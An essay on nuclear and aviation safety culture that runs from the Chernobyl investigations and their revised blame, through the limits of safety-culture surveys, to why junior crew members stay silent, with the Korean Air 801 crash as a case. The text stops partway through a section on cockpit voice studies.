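# Safety culture under hierarchy, and whether AI developers can adopt it

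## How the Chernobyl investigations produced the idea of safety culture

Safety culture is the set of characteristics and attitudes, in an organisation and its people, that gives safety the attention its importance warrants. The idea comes from the nuclear industry. It rests on the claim that a faulty valve or a careless operator seldom explains an accident alone, because much also depends on how the organisation ranks safety against its other goals. Aviation, medicine and the oil industry have since adopted the idea, and some researchers now recommend it to the companies that train the most capable AI models.

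The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), coined the term "safety culture" in 1986, after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. At the time, the group blamed mainly the operators. Six years later, with better evidence, it moved much of the blame to the people who had designed, approved and regulated the reactor.

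### The night of 26 April 1986

Chernobyl's Unit 4 was an RBMK-1000, a Soviet reactor in which water boils in vertical tubes that run through a large stack of graphite. The graphite slows neutrons down, which sustains the chain reaction. The water carries off heat and absorbs some neutrons, but steam absorbs far fewer. More boiling can therefore raise the power, which causes more boiling. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient (the "voids" are steam bubbles). Other effects outweighed it at high power, but not at low power with few control rods in the core.

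The control rods, which absorb neutrons, were used both to adjust the reactor's power and to shut it down. Unit 4 had 211 of them, and in an emergency they took 18 seconds to insert fully.

The staff had planned a test for the night the unit shut down for maintenance. If the station lost outside power, the cooling pumps would slow down before the diesel generators could take over. A turbine keeps spinning for a while after its steam stops, and the aim was to use that energy to shorten the time the pumps would go without power, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. A trial at Unit 3 in 1982 had failed, and Unit 4 had gone into service in December 1983 without the test.

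The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), better known as INSAG-7, gives the most detailed account of what followed and reprints the findings of a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg. Operators began lowering the power soon after one in the morning on 25 April. At 14:00 the controller of the Kiev grid asked them to postpone the test, and the reactor ran at half power for nine more hours. After a cut in power, xenon-135, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the core and lowers the power further. At 00:28 on 26 April, while an operator was switching from one automatic control system to another, the power fell from about 500 megawatts of heat to 30. The operators pulled out more control rods to raise it again despite the xenon. By about 01:00 they had the reactor steady at 200 megawatts, and they went ahead with the test although its programme called for at least 700.

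At 01:23:04 the operators cut the steam to the turbine. For the next half-minute the instruments showed nothing that required them to intervene. At 01:23:40 the senior reactor control engineer pressed the emergency button, which sends the control rods into the core. The Shteynberg commission could not establish why he did so. Three seconds later the alarms for a runaway rise in power came on, and six seconds after that a signal indicated that fuel channels had burst. The rods jammed about halfway down.

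The emergency shutdown button probably made things worse. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each control rod, and when a rod was fully out, 1.25 metres of water stood beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so this at first sped up the reaction there. The size of the effect depended on how many rods started from the top. Operators measured that by the reactivity margin, the number of rods' worth of absorber still in the core. In calculations made after the accident, an emergency shutdown with a margin of about thirty rods strongly slowed the reaction at once, while one with a margin of seven sped it up for the first eight seconds. Engineers at another plant later worked out from Unit 4's magnetic tapes that the margin just before the test was eight.

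INSAG never claimed to be certain what triggered the accident. In 1992 it thought the control rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor", but said a pump failure or a burst channel could have set off much the same accident.

The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, reports in *Chernobyl Accident 1986* that two workers died in the explosion and 28 more people died of acute radiation syndrome within weeks. It also cites a United Nations committee's figure of about 5,000 thyroid cancers, 15 of them fatal. Estimates of the final toll differ widely. The authorities evacuated 135,000 people.

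### The diagnosis of 1986: operators who broke rules

In August 1986 Soviet scientists presented their account of the accident to more than 500 experts in Vienna. INSAG then had one week to write the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. The report relies almost wholly on information from the Soviet delegation, and INSAG conceded that it would be surprising if every detail proved correct.

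INSAG called errors and violations of procedure the major factors in the accident and described the operators' conduct as a "series of wilful violations", although it also discussed the reactor's positive void coefficient and noted that the design relied heavily on operators doing the right thing. It therefore recommended that one senior member of the operations staff hold complete authority over the safety of the plant, that staff be given properly reviewed procedures, and that management create and maintain a "nuclear safety culture", to be "used in conjunction with the necessary disciplinary measures".

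The phrase "safety culture" was therefore first presented as a remedy for undisciplined operators, which suited the Soviet government. Mikhail Gorbachev had already named "discipline, order and organization" among the lessons of Chernobyl in a television speech on 14 May, which an IAEA document quotes.

### The correction of 1992

Outsiders began to find problems with the Soviet account when they tried to reproduce it. Some analysts found that the void coefficient alone, at values that fitted the state of the core, could hardly produce a power surge like the one the Soviet scientists had described. They proposed the control rods as another mechanism. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect at a conference in 1987. The Shteynberg commission, which the Soviet nuclear regulator set up in 1990, then compared the charges against the operators with the rulebooks in force at the time.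 INSAG accepted most of the commission's findings.

| What INSAG wrote in 1986 | What it concluded in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Safety procedures forbade continuous running below 700 megawatts. | No such rule existed, though it should have. INSAG had relied on oral statements by Soviet experts. |
| Running the extra pumps broke station procedures. | No document forbade running all eight pumps. The flow through some of them did exceed the limits. |
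| Isolating the emergency cooling system broke the rules. | The chief engineer could authorise it, and did. It played no part in the explosion. |
| The operators blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor. | Procedures required the block at low power. That shutdown might well have destroyed the reactor a little sooner. |
| A printout warned the operator that the reactivity margin was too low, and he began the test anyway. | He probably did not know the margin. Running below the limit was a violation, but it mattered for reasons nobody had explained to him. |

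The last row matters most. The operating procedures told staff to shut the reactor down if the margin fell to fifteen rods, and they did run below that, for hours on 25 April as well as during the test. The limit was easy to neglect because staff did not know its full purpose and could not readily see the margin. They understood it as a way of keeping the power evenly spread through a very large core. Nobody had told them that a low margin also enlarged the void coefficient, or that it could make the emergency shutdown increase the reactor's power. The control room had no alarm for the margin, and the computer that calculated it stood some 50 metres from the control desk and needed ten to fifteen minutes per calculation.

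The commission also argued that a similar accident could have happened without any operator breaking a rule, which is a strong argument against blaming the shift. Suppose the reactor is running normally at full power with a margin of 26 rods, and an automatic system cuts the power to 200 or 300 megawatts, as it was designed to. Within about an hour, xenon could bring the margin below 15 rods. Any attempt to shut down the reactor from there could have repeated the events of 26 April.

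INSAG still criticised the staff. Some of the harshest criticism in INSAG-7 is of their decision to change the test on the spot, instead of stopping to think, when the power would not return to 700 megawatts. INSAG also objected that the emergency cooling system had been out of use for about eleven hours, which did no harm that night but showed how lightly people at the plant treated such things. These criticisms are sound, and they concern judgement more than obedience.

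Anatoly Dyatlov, who had been the plant's deputy chief engineer and had supervised the test, rejected even the revised version. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, published in Nuclear Engineering International, Dyatlov (1995) disputed the physics, in particular the claim that a high flow of coolant had made the water boil at the very bottom of the core. He pointed out that he had raised the objection with the head of the IAEA in 1987. A Soviet court had sentenced him to ten years, so he had a strong motive to dispute the findings. His objection concerns hydraulics and has no bearing on who knew about the rods.

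### What the designers knew

Quite a lot of people knew about the RBMK's design problems before the Chernobyl accident. On 30 November 1975 an accident at Leningrad Unit 1, the first RBMK, released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. But within six months the ministry responsible for the reactor's design had set up a commission, whose members discussed the danger of a sudden rise in steam and recommended work on a faster shutdown system. Those recommendations make little sense if a defective channel was the only cause, and the Shteynberg commission inferred that the members had understood the real one. Nobody told those in charge of running the other RBMK plants, and the operators at Chernobyl did not learn what had happened at Leningrad or why.

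The rod effect came to light in late 1983, when physicists measured it while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. They also measured it during the start-up of Chernobyl Unit 4. In December 1983 the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, the RBMK's scientific manager, wrote that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might speed up the reaction, and that closer analysis would probably turn up "other dangerous situations". In February 1984 the chief design engineer's organisation told all the RBMK plants that it intended to let operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods and to require the others to stay at least half a metre into the core.

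No one changed the operating instructions or redesigned the rods, and the IAEA group wrote in 1992 that "apparently the matter was forgotten". The group reported a widespread view that the conditions in which the effect would matter would never arise.

Secrecy explains Leningrad fairly well, but not Ignalina, where the designers did write to the plants. Nobody had both the duty and the power to make sure the 1984 warning was acted on. The regulator was poorly placed to do so, because until 1984 it had been a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. Soviet rules required designers to list every departure from the safety regulations and get it authorised. The commission found that the design of Unit 4 breached nine articles of those regulations, and the designers had listed none of the breaches. Officially, then, there were no departures to compensate for or warn operators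 about. Inside the plants, bonuses and penalties favoured output over safety whenever the two conflicted.

The pattern continued after the explosion. On 1 May 1986 V. P. Volkov, who led the Kurchatov Institute's research group on RBMK safety, told its director, A. P. Aleksandrov, that the design of the core had caused the accident, not the actions of the staff. Later that month he wrote to the country's leaders. In June Aleksandrov chaired two meetings of the scientific council that weighed the evidence, although his institute had scientific responsibility for the reactor. The council attributed the accident to personnel errors, and the Soviet delegation took that version to Vienna.

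In 1992 INSAG concluded that the accident had "flowed from deficient safety culture", both at the plant and in the Soviet organisations for design, operation and regulation. This charge was far broader than the one in 1986. People disagree about whether a term applied this broadly still explains anything.

### What INSAG meant by the term

After 1986, people in the nuclear industry began using the phrase "safety culture" without agreeing on its meaning. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), or INSAG-4, was an attempt to settle the matter. It defines safety culture as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that, "as an overriding priority", a nuclear plant's safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance".

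The wording deliberately covers both structures and attitudes. INSAG thought good procedures were not enough if people followed them mechanically. Because attitudes are hard to observe, it proposed judging them by what they lead to, and supplied long lists of questions to help. It expected every organisation to respond, "But this is what we do already".

INSAG described demands at three levels:

- **Policy.** Governments pass the laws and give regulators enough money, staff and power to work without undue interference. The top of each company states in writing that safety comes before production and project schedules where they conflict, and pays for what this requires.
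- **Managers.** They define who is responsible for what, train people, check the work and decide what earns a reward. Bonuses should not depend on output alone. Managers may punish gross negligence, but not in a way that leads people to hide their errors.
- **Individuals.** INSAG asks three things of them: a questioning attitude, a rigorous and prudent approach, and communication.

A questioning attitude means asking questions before starting a task. INSAG lists eleven, including "Do I understand the task?", "Are there any unusual circumstances?" and "What can go wrong?". The rigorous and prudent approach includes following procedures, avoiding shortcuts, and stopping to think when a problem arises. Communication includes getting information from others and passing it on, reporting the results of work whether routine or unusual, and suggesting improvements. Speaking up to a superior and reporting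 incidents both fall under communication, but INSAG says little about how a junior person should do either when the boss doesn't want to hear it.

The control room at Unit 4 shows how the levels depend on one another, because a questioning attitude helps only as far as operators have the information to answer their questions. An operator who asked whether there were any unusual circumstances would have had to answer yes, and that alone was reason to stop. But an operator who asked what could go wrong if he pressed the emergency button would have got the wrong answer, because the people who knew about the danger had not put it in the instructions.

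### Three things "hierarchy" can mean

Unit 4 belonged to a steeply hierarchical state, but "hierarchy" can mean at least three different things. The investigations bear differently on whether each of them caused the accident.

A formal chain of command establishes who may give orders to whom and who is responsible for the result. INSAG favoured this, and the IAEA guidance of 1991 calls for "strong lines of authority", with clear reporting lines and few interfaces between units. By that standard, Soviet nuclear power had too little hierarchy. A plant needed clearance for every crucial decision from the chief design engineer, the scientific manager, the general designer and the regulator, but of these only the regulator bore any responsibility for the consequences. Ministries made the most important general decisions, and repeated reorganisations had abolished some of the bodies that had made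 earlier ones. The Shteynberg commission concluded that the country had dangerous facilities for which no one was responsible.

Power distance is how far the less powerful members of a society or an organisation accept that power is unequal, which an organisation chart does not show. In 1986 the IAEA group remarked that the best ways of winning operators' support for procedures might differ between national cultures, but it did not pursue the point. Its closing list of causes in 1992 includes inadequate safety analysis, poor procedures, bad exchange of information and a regulator unable to resist pressure for production, but not subordinates too deferential to object. Although Chernobyl gave safety culture its name, it provides little evidence on whether a junior can contradict a superior.

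A state can also direct an organisation by setting its goals, deadlines or senior appointments, and the Soviet case is an especially clear example. In September 1966 the Council of Ministers decreed 11.9 gigawatts of new nuclear capacity by 1977, including 8 gigawatts from RBMK-1000 reactors. The planners of the Chernobyl station compared three designs, and the RBMK had the worst engineering and economic figures. The ministries first approved a different reactor, then switched to the RBMK because its equipment was easier to get.

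An organisation can have any one of these without the others. A government can own a power company without interfering with its regulator. A ship can have strict ranks and a captain whom everyone feels free to correct. A start-up with hardly any ranks, and no minister above it, may have engineers who never contradict its founder.

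## What safety culture means and whether it can be measured

Safety culture includes structures as well as attitudes, which makes it hard to measure. Most people who try to measure it capture something narrower. A staff survey, for example, may not reveal that engineers never contradict their founder.

### Culture, climate, systems and compliance

Safety climate is what staff say about safety when surveyed at a particular time. A safety management system formally sets out who is responsible for what, how staff assess risks, and what auditors check. Compliance means doing what the rules require. All three are easier to observe than safety culture, and people often mistake them for it.

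Reiman and Rollenhagen (2017), in the handbook chapter *Safety Culture*, describe climate as the surface of a culture at a given time. The culture changes more slowly, and its members mostly take it for granted. The chapter draws on the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, who divided culture into three layers. The top layer is what a visitor can see, such as rules, equipment and behaviour. The middle layer is the values people profess, and the bottom layer is assumptions so familiar that nobody states them. A questionnaire can capture professed values fairly easily, but it may miss the unstated assumptions, which strongly influence what people treat as a warning sign.

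BP's Texas City refinery had many of the formal parts of a safety program but lacked a safety culture. An explosion there on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Silbey (2009) recounts in *Taming Prometheus* that the company ran many safety initiatives and judged its safety largely by individual injury rates, which were improving. Those rates mostly reflect slips and falls, and reveal little about process safety, meaning whether the design, maintenance and management of a plant keep its dangerous materials under control. An independent panel found that all five of BP's US refineries tolerated serious departures from safe practice. Without a healthy safety culture, the panel wrote, "even the best safety management systems will be largely ineffective".

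Breaking safety rules can also make people safer. On 28 November 2004, gas blew out of a well under Snorre A, a Norwegian platform in the North Sea. According to World Oil (2008), about 35 people stayed aboard to regain control, and they broke several safety regulations when they restored main power and pumped drilling mud into the well. They brought the well under control, but an auditor using a compliance checklist would have counted those violations against them.

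### Reason's five components

The British psychologist James Reason divided safety culture into parts in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). His central aim was an informed culture, in which the people who run a system know the current state of the human, technical and organisational factors that its safety depends on. Accidents are too rare to teach them this, so they also need a reporting culture, in which staff report errors and near misses. Staff will do this only in a just culture, where they trust managers not to punish honest mistakes but everyone understands that recklessness still has consequences. In a flexible culture, control passes in an emergency from the senior person to whoever on the spot knows most, and returns afterwards. In a learning culture, people are willing to draw the right conclusions from what staff report and to carry out large reforms if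 needed.

Incident reporting thus has its own component in the scheme, and just culture exists largely to support it. A questioning attitude is less visible, though everything else depends on it, because people have to notice a problem before they can report it.

Speaking up is the hardest to place. A report can be filed the next morning with an office that has no power over the person who wrote it, whereas speaking up happens on the spot, to someone who does have that power. It therefore needs something like Reason's flexible culture, where the superior is prepared to give way. An organisation could receive many reports without having such a culture.

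### How assessors look for it

Surveys are the cheapest method and the easiest to compare across sites. In most, staff rate how far they agree with a list of statements. In others, they pick which of five descriptions best fits their workplace on each topic. The descriptions form a "ladder" that runs from "pathological" through reactive, calculative and proactive to "generative". Interviewers can ask what an answer meant. Observers can see whether anyone raises a doubt in a planning meeting, and documents show what managers decided when safety cost money.

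Questionnaires and interviews can give different results. In *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, Rolfsen reports that they differed in a 2010 assessment of Norway's national rail administration, and concludes that questionnaires alone were insufficient. The administration then worked hard to improve, but a 2011 follow-up suggested that these efforts suffered from much the same organisational weaknesses they were meant to fix.

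The IAEA sends teams of outside experts to assess safety culture at nuclear plants, usually alongside its wider reviews of operational safety. The teams use documents, questionnaires, interviews, group discussions and observation. They first try to describe the culture as they find it, then compare it with the agency's standards. They come only at a country's invitation, so a government can avoid an assessment by not requesting one.

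### Whether good scores go with safer plants

An earlier review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that belief in safety culture was widespread, but that evidence of its effect was easier to find in the chemical industry than in nuclear power. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) looked for such evidence in nuclear power. Two of them worked for the NRC and the third for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body, which owned the survey data they used.

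In the summer of 2010 they surveyed randomly chosen staff at 63 sites, 97% of the US total. About 48% of those invited responded, which left 2,876 usable answers, or 46 per site on average. The final questionnaire had 60 statements, each rated from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged the answers for each site and compared the result with the site's record in 2010 and again in 2011. A correlation of −1 would mean that records worsened exactly in step with falling scores, and 0 would mean no linear relation. These are some of the results for the overall score, with an asterisk where the correlation was statistically significant:

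| Outcome at the site | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Concerns that staff took to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings with a cause related to safety culture | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Impurities and corrosion products in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Rate of events due to human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
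| Industrial accidents to staff | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Across all eleven outcomes and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations were significant, where chance alone would produce about one, so the score is very probably related to at least some of the outcomes. The significant correlations were modest, from −0.26 to −0.45. Squaring them shows that roughly 7% to 20% of the variation between sites goes along with the score. The pattern was also inconsistent, since only three outcomes were significantly related to the overall score in both years.

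Of the nine themes in the survey, questioning attitude had the most consistent link with any outcome. Sites that scored lower on it tended to have more staff taking concerns to the regulator, with correlations of −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011. Morrow and colleagues suggest that employees go to the regulator when they have lost confidence in the plant's own process. That is plausible, but a count of complaints is ambiguous, because a site with none may be fixing its problems or may have staff who are too scared to report them.

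These figures also do not show that culture caused the better record, as the researchers stress. Good funding and newer equipment could give a plant both happier staff and fewer shutdowns. A bad year could lead staff to give more negative answers. Inspectors who know a plant's reputation may find more of what they expect. None of the outcomes was a serious nuclear accident, which the concept was invented to prevent.

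Meta-analyses, which pool many earlier studies, give figures of similar size for injuries at work. According to Morrow and colleagues, *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) found a mean correlation of −0.39 between an organisation's safety climate and safety outcomes across six studies. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies by whether researchers measured a group's safety climate before or after the injuries. The corrected correlation was −0.24 across 11 samples when they measured climate first, and −0.29 across 10 samples when the injuries came first.

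Beus and colleagues conclude that injuries predict climate better than climate predicts injuries, but the gap is small, the margins of error overlap heavily, and an earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke found the reverse. Their work does show that climate and injuries may each influence the other, so a study that surveys people after their accidents can't be taken as evidence that attitudes prevent accidents. They also found that climate scores predicted injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, so an old survey is probably a poor guide.

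### Inferring the culture from the accident

Investigators usually discover a deficient safety culture after an accident, as INSAG did in 1992. If the accident is the evidence for the bad culture, and the bad culture then explains the accident, the explanation is circular. Myers and colleagues (2014) object that safety researchers have stretched "culture" to cover behaviour and organisational structure as well as beliefs, and then treated it as a cause of events. Such a broad definition makes it hard to separate the cause from what it is supposed to explain.

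*Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a study of the Norwegian oil industry, warns that investigators who cite "culture" as a cause may stop looking for other causes too early. Investigators there had attributed widespread rule-breaking to poor culture, and companies may have responded by enforcing the rules more strictly, which would not address whether the rules made sense.

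One way to avoid this circularity is to use evidence from before the accident. The Kurchatov Institute's letter of December 1983 about the control rods would have been damning even if Unit 4 had never exploded. The same test works for successes. Reiman and Rollenhagen credit a strong safety culture for the survival of Japan's Onagawa nuclear plant, the one closest to the centre of the 2011 earthquake. Its owner had built it 14.8 metres above sea level, although the owner's research at the time showed that tsunamis there averaged about 3 metres. The 2011 tsunami was 14.3 metres high. Luck played some part, since the margin was only half a metre, but the owner's caution predates the tsunami by decades.

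Another option is to measure the culture first and wait to see what follows. The US National Academies recommend that offshore operators assess their safety cultures regularly because the results "hold promise" as early warnings. Morrow's figures for 2011 give that some support, but two well-documented cases do not.

The Norwegian researcher Stian Antonsen, in *Assessing safety culture*, compared a 2003 survey on Snorre A with two investigations of the blowout there a year later. According to Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, the survey's results were the opposite of what the investigators found. They report a similar result from a Dutch air force helicopter squadron, where 31 of the 76 members filled in a ladder survey in 2013. A few weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with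 its rotor blades while taxiing. The survey had rated the squadron very mature in balancing safety against the mission and in handling rule-breaking. The accident investigators, who worked independently, named both among the causes.

These cases are a good reason to distrust a high score, but they are weaker evidence that scores mislead in general. Both entered the literature because of an accident, and nobody wrote a paper about the squadrons that scored well and had no accident. Allowing for this selection, and judging by the numbers alone, I think scores averaged over dozens of plants carry some information, but a single organisation's score is a poor basis for predicting its next accident.

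### Shared values and unequal power

"Culture" suggests something a group shares. Henriqson and colleagues (2014), in *The constitution and effects of safety culture as an object*, note, citing Antonsen, that calls for a "good safety culture" often presuppose agreement about values and risks. Antonsen's 2009 article, "Safety Culture and the Issue of Power", addressed the neglect of power, and a later chapter, *Revisiting the issue of power in safety research*, returns to that article.

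Silbey, a sociologist, goes further and argues that talk of safety culture leaves out conflicts of interest and inequalities of authority, and often ends up holding the lowest-ranking workers responsible. The Texas City case supports her argument. BP's own inquiry listed worker fatigue among the root causes, but the independent panel traced the fatigue to managers, who relied on routine overtime to meet production needs instead of hiring more people.

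Morrow's data also give reason to doubt how much colleagues share a view of their workplace. The published test statistics imply that differences between plants accounted for only about 5% of the variation in individual scores, and about 2% for willingness to raise concerns. The rest was variation between people at the same plant. Some of that is survey noise, but two colleagues could evidently give very different accounts of the same workplace.

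Defenders of the concept have decent answers. INSAG's own guidance listed requirements for governments and managers before those for individuals. Survey researchers also ask about management. A third of Morrow's 60 statements concerned management's commitment to safety, and Beus and colleagues found perceived management commitment to be the most robust predictor of injuries. Reiman and Rollenhagen add that a good safety culture does not require agreement. They write that where managers are not committed to safety, disobedience and whistleblowing can be signs of a good culture among staff below them.

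In *Safety culture and power*, Tear and Reader (2018) analysed survey answers from 13,573 people at 21 national air traffic control providers. Managers rated safety culture higher than front-line staff did, and the gap was wider in countries with greater power distance. This answers the criticism that surveys can't detect hierarchy. However, a single average for a site or company hides the hierarchy Silbey is asking about. The obvious remedy is to publish results by rank.

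### How fear can raise a score

Surveys have a further problem when staff fear the people who commissioned them. For example, two hypothetical plants might each have 100 workers. A survey asks the workers how strongly they agree, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), that after making a mistake, "I am not afraid to report it to my supervisor".

At plant A, 40 workers are afraid. The survey form has fields for work group and contractor status, and most of the frightened workers suspect that a manager could work out who wrote what. Only 10 admit their fear and answer 2. The other 30 answer 6, like their 60 unafraid colleagues, so the average is 5.6. At plant B, only 20 workers are afraid, but they trust the survey and all answer 2. The other 80 answer 6, so the average is 5.2, a worse score than plant A's even though plant A has twice as many frightened workers.

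Now suppose each plant has 20 injuries a year. Workers at A report 8 of them and workers at B report 18. A then appears to have both the better climate and the safer record. The injury studies look for this relationship, but here fear alone has produced it. Such under-reporting is realistic. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, for reasons that include fear of discipline and the loss of incentives. An unplanned reactor shutdown is much harder to hide, so Morrow's correlations with shutdowns deserve more weight than correlations with injury counts.

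Staff who are afraid to speak up do not always rate their organisation's safety culture highly. In Tear and Reader's study, staff in countries with high power distance gave lower ratings than staff elsewhere, even though deference might have been expected to raise them. In *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017), the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, cites numerous surveys in which an unacceptably high share of the NRC's own employees admitted to fear of reprisal. How candidly staff answer probably depends a lot on whether they believe their answers are untraceable. An assessor who doubts that they believe this can bring in outside interviewers, check which groups failed to respond, and compare the scores with the number of near misses that staff report.

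## Speaking up to a superior: evidence from cockpits, control centres and mountains

Cockpit recordings are better evidence than surveys of whether people will warn a superior of a danger without being asked, because frightened staff may hide their fear in a survey. Every airliner carries a recorder that preserves what the crew said before a crash.

### Why subordinates stay silent

On 10 March 1989 an Air Ontario jet crashed on take-off from Dryden, Canada, because of ice on its wings, killing 24 people. AeroSafety World (2012) reports that several passengers, the flight attendants and two of the airline's captains, who were travelling as passengers, had noticed the ice, but the attendants did not tell the pilots.

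Sonia Hartwick, one of the attendants, later testified about her reasons. She trusted the pilots to be aware of every situation, so she had reason to doubt that her own worry mattered. She expected to look stupid, as she felt she had when she raised safety concerns before. She also expected to achieve little, because pilots had seemed uninterested and she thought management did not support attendants who raised concerns. And with two captains in the cabin, anyone on board could assume that somebody better qualified would speak. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act when more people see the problem.

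These considerations multiply, so a few moderate doubts can be enough to keep someone silent. Suppose a first officer (the co-pilot) thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is real, a 40% chance that the captain would act on a warning, and a 50% chance that nobody else will give one. Speaking up then has only a 10% chance of making a difference (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5), while the awkwardness is nearly certain. An AI engineer who worries about a model faces much the same calculation, but usually has more time to think.

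Crew members often stay silent even at well-run airlines. In *Silence That May Kill* (Bienefeld and Grote, 2012), 1,751 crew members at one airline reported staying silent on half the occasions when they could have spoken up. First officers and pursers (the senior cabin attendants) stayed silent most often. The crew's main reasons were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment and operational pressures. According to HuffPost, age, gender and length of service made no apparent difference, and the airline had a good safety record and better safety training than most. The figure of one half is rough because it depends on people's memories and comes from a single company.

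People also stay silent for reasons other than fear. Ceken and Unsal interviewed 21 flight attendants for *Cabin crew members' silence* and found nine reasons for silence, including workload, ignorance of the rules and laziness.

Personality may matter less in the cockpit than people think. Psych Safety's *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*, an online summary, describes a 1998 paper in which Milanovich, Driskell, Stout and Salas rejected the usual story of macho captains and unassertive first officers. They argued that in the cockpit, as elsewhere, people give more weight to those who rank higher. Psych Safety's *Hierarchy in the Cockpit* describes an experiment that fits this view. Participants played first officers, and how far they deferred depended on how much authority they thought the captain had, not on how trustworthy they found him. They also took longer to decide to oppose him than to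 go along. The participants had almost no flying experience, so trained pilots might behave differently.

### Psychological safety

Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, defined psychological safety in 1999 as team members' shared belief that they can safely take interpersonal risks, such as asking a question or admitting a mistake.

Her interest came from a study, published in 1996, in which she compared medication errors in eight hospital units. She expected the better-led teams to make fewer errors, but the units whose nurses rated their leadership more highly had higher rates of detected errors. She attributed this to nurses in those units being more willing to discuss mistakes, so that more came to light. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, interviewed staff and observed the units, and found that the units differed widely in how openly people talked about errors.

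The study shows that a low error count is poor evidence of a good team. It can't show that the well-led teams made fewer mistakes, because it covered only eight units and nobody could count the errors that stayed hidden.

Psychological safety can exist in a hierarchy. A captain can keep the final decision and still make it easy for the crew to object, and the US nuclear navy enforces strict rank while demanding that its people ask questions.

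### Crew resource management

Airlines have tried since the early 1980s to train crews to speak up to their captains. Much of the push for this training came after United Airlines flight 173 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, in December 1978 while the captain was preoccupied with a landing-gear problem. The other two men in the cockpit had mentioned the fuel, but never forcefully enough to make him land.

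The training became known as crew resource management (CRM). It teaches juniors to challenge their captains and captains to invite challenges. Many courses give juniors a sequence to follow: get the captain's attention, state the concern, describe the problem, propose a solution and ask for agreement. A first officer might say, "Captain, I'm worried about our height. We're at 1,800 feet and we should be at 2,000. Let's climb back. Do you agree?" The fixed wording makes it socially easier to speak up, because the first officer is following procedure rather than improvising an accusation.

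Airlines can also change how pilots divide the work. The two pilots generally take turns, one flying while the other monitors. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) studied 37 serious accidents at US airlines between 1978 and 1990 and found that the captain had been flying in more than 80% of them, far above the half one would expect if it made no difference who flew. First officers' failure to challenge the captain's errors was a frequent factor. Some airlines therefore have the first officer fly the approach while the captain monitors until just before landing. The NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) explains that captains find it easier to correct first officers than first officers do to correct captains.

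### The Guam crash of 1997

Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul, flew into Nimitz Hill on Guam at 01:42 on 6 August 1997. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died.

The glideslope, a radio beam that normally guides planes down to the runway at Guam, was out of service. The crew instead had to descend in steps, using their distance from a beacon on Nimitz Hill, 3.3 nautical miles short of the runway. They had to stay above 2,000 feet until 1.6 miles before the beacon, then above 1,440 feet until they had passed it, and only then could they descend to 560 feet.

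The captain was an experienced pilot who had won a company safety award three months earlier. In his briefing, he assumed the crew would see the runway. He mentioned that the glideslope was out and gave the final minimum height, but left out the step-down heights before it. At 01:21 he said, "eh...really...sleepy."

The crew became confused at about 01:40. The flight engineer asked whether the glideslope was working, and the captain said it was. Someone asked why it was working. The first officer said, "not useable". Meanwhile, the captain had the first officer set the autopilot for 1,440 feet, and later for 560, each time before the plane had reached the point where it could safely descend that far. At 01:41:14 the plane was passing 1,800 feet, already too low. The first officer acknowledged the clearance to land and said nothing about the height.

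Twelve seconds before impact, an automatic voice called "minimums", and three seconds later it warned that the plane was sinking too fast. The first officer replied, "sink rate okay". With six seconds left he said, "let's make a missed approach", meaning they should abandon the landing and climb. He repeated it, the flight engineer said "go around", and the captain finally agreed. The NTSB calculated that a climb begun at the "minimums" call would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet. A climb begun when the first officer first suggested it might have cleared the hill if the captain had pulled up hard.

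The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly, and his colleagues' failure to monitor and cross-check him. It could not determine why nobody had challenged him earlier. The briefing may have left them unprepared, they may have misunderstood the situation as he did, or they may have seen his errors and been unwilling to confront him.

The evidence fits misunderstanding at least as well as deference. "Sink rate okay" suggests that the speaker did not know he was about to hit a hill. Investigators also found an out-of-date chart in the cockpit with different heights and distances, and the first officer may have been using it. But Korean Air's director of academic flight training testified that the company had found it hard to teach some first officers and flight engineers to challenge captains. Korean Air had taught CRM since December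 1986, but the first officer on flight 801 had never attended the course.

### What crews say before a crash

The first officer's last-second warning was typical. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analysed transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Research assistants identified every remark in which a captain, first officer or flight engineer raised a hazard, then checked how colleagues responded within the next three remarks. Someone raised a hazard in all but two of the accidents, and one of those two was the bombing of Air India flight 182.

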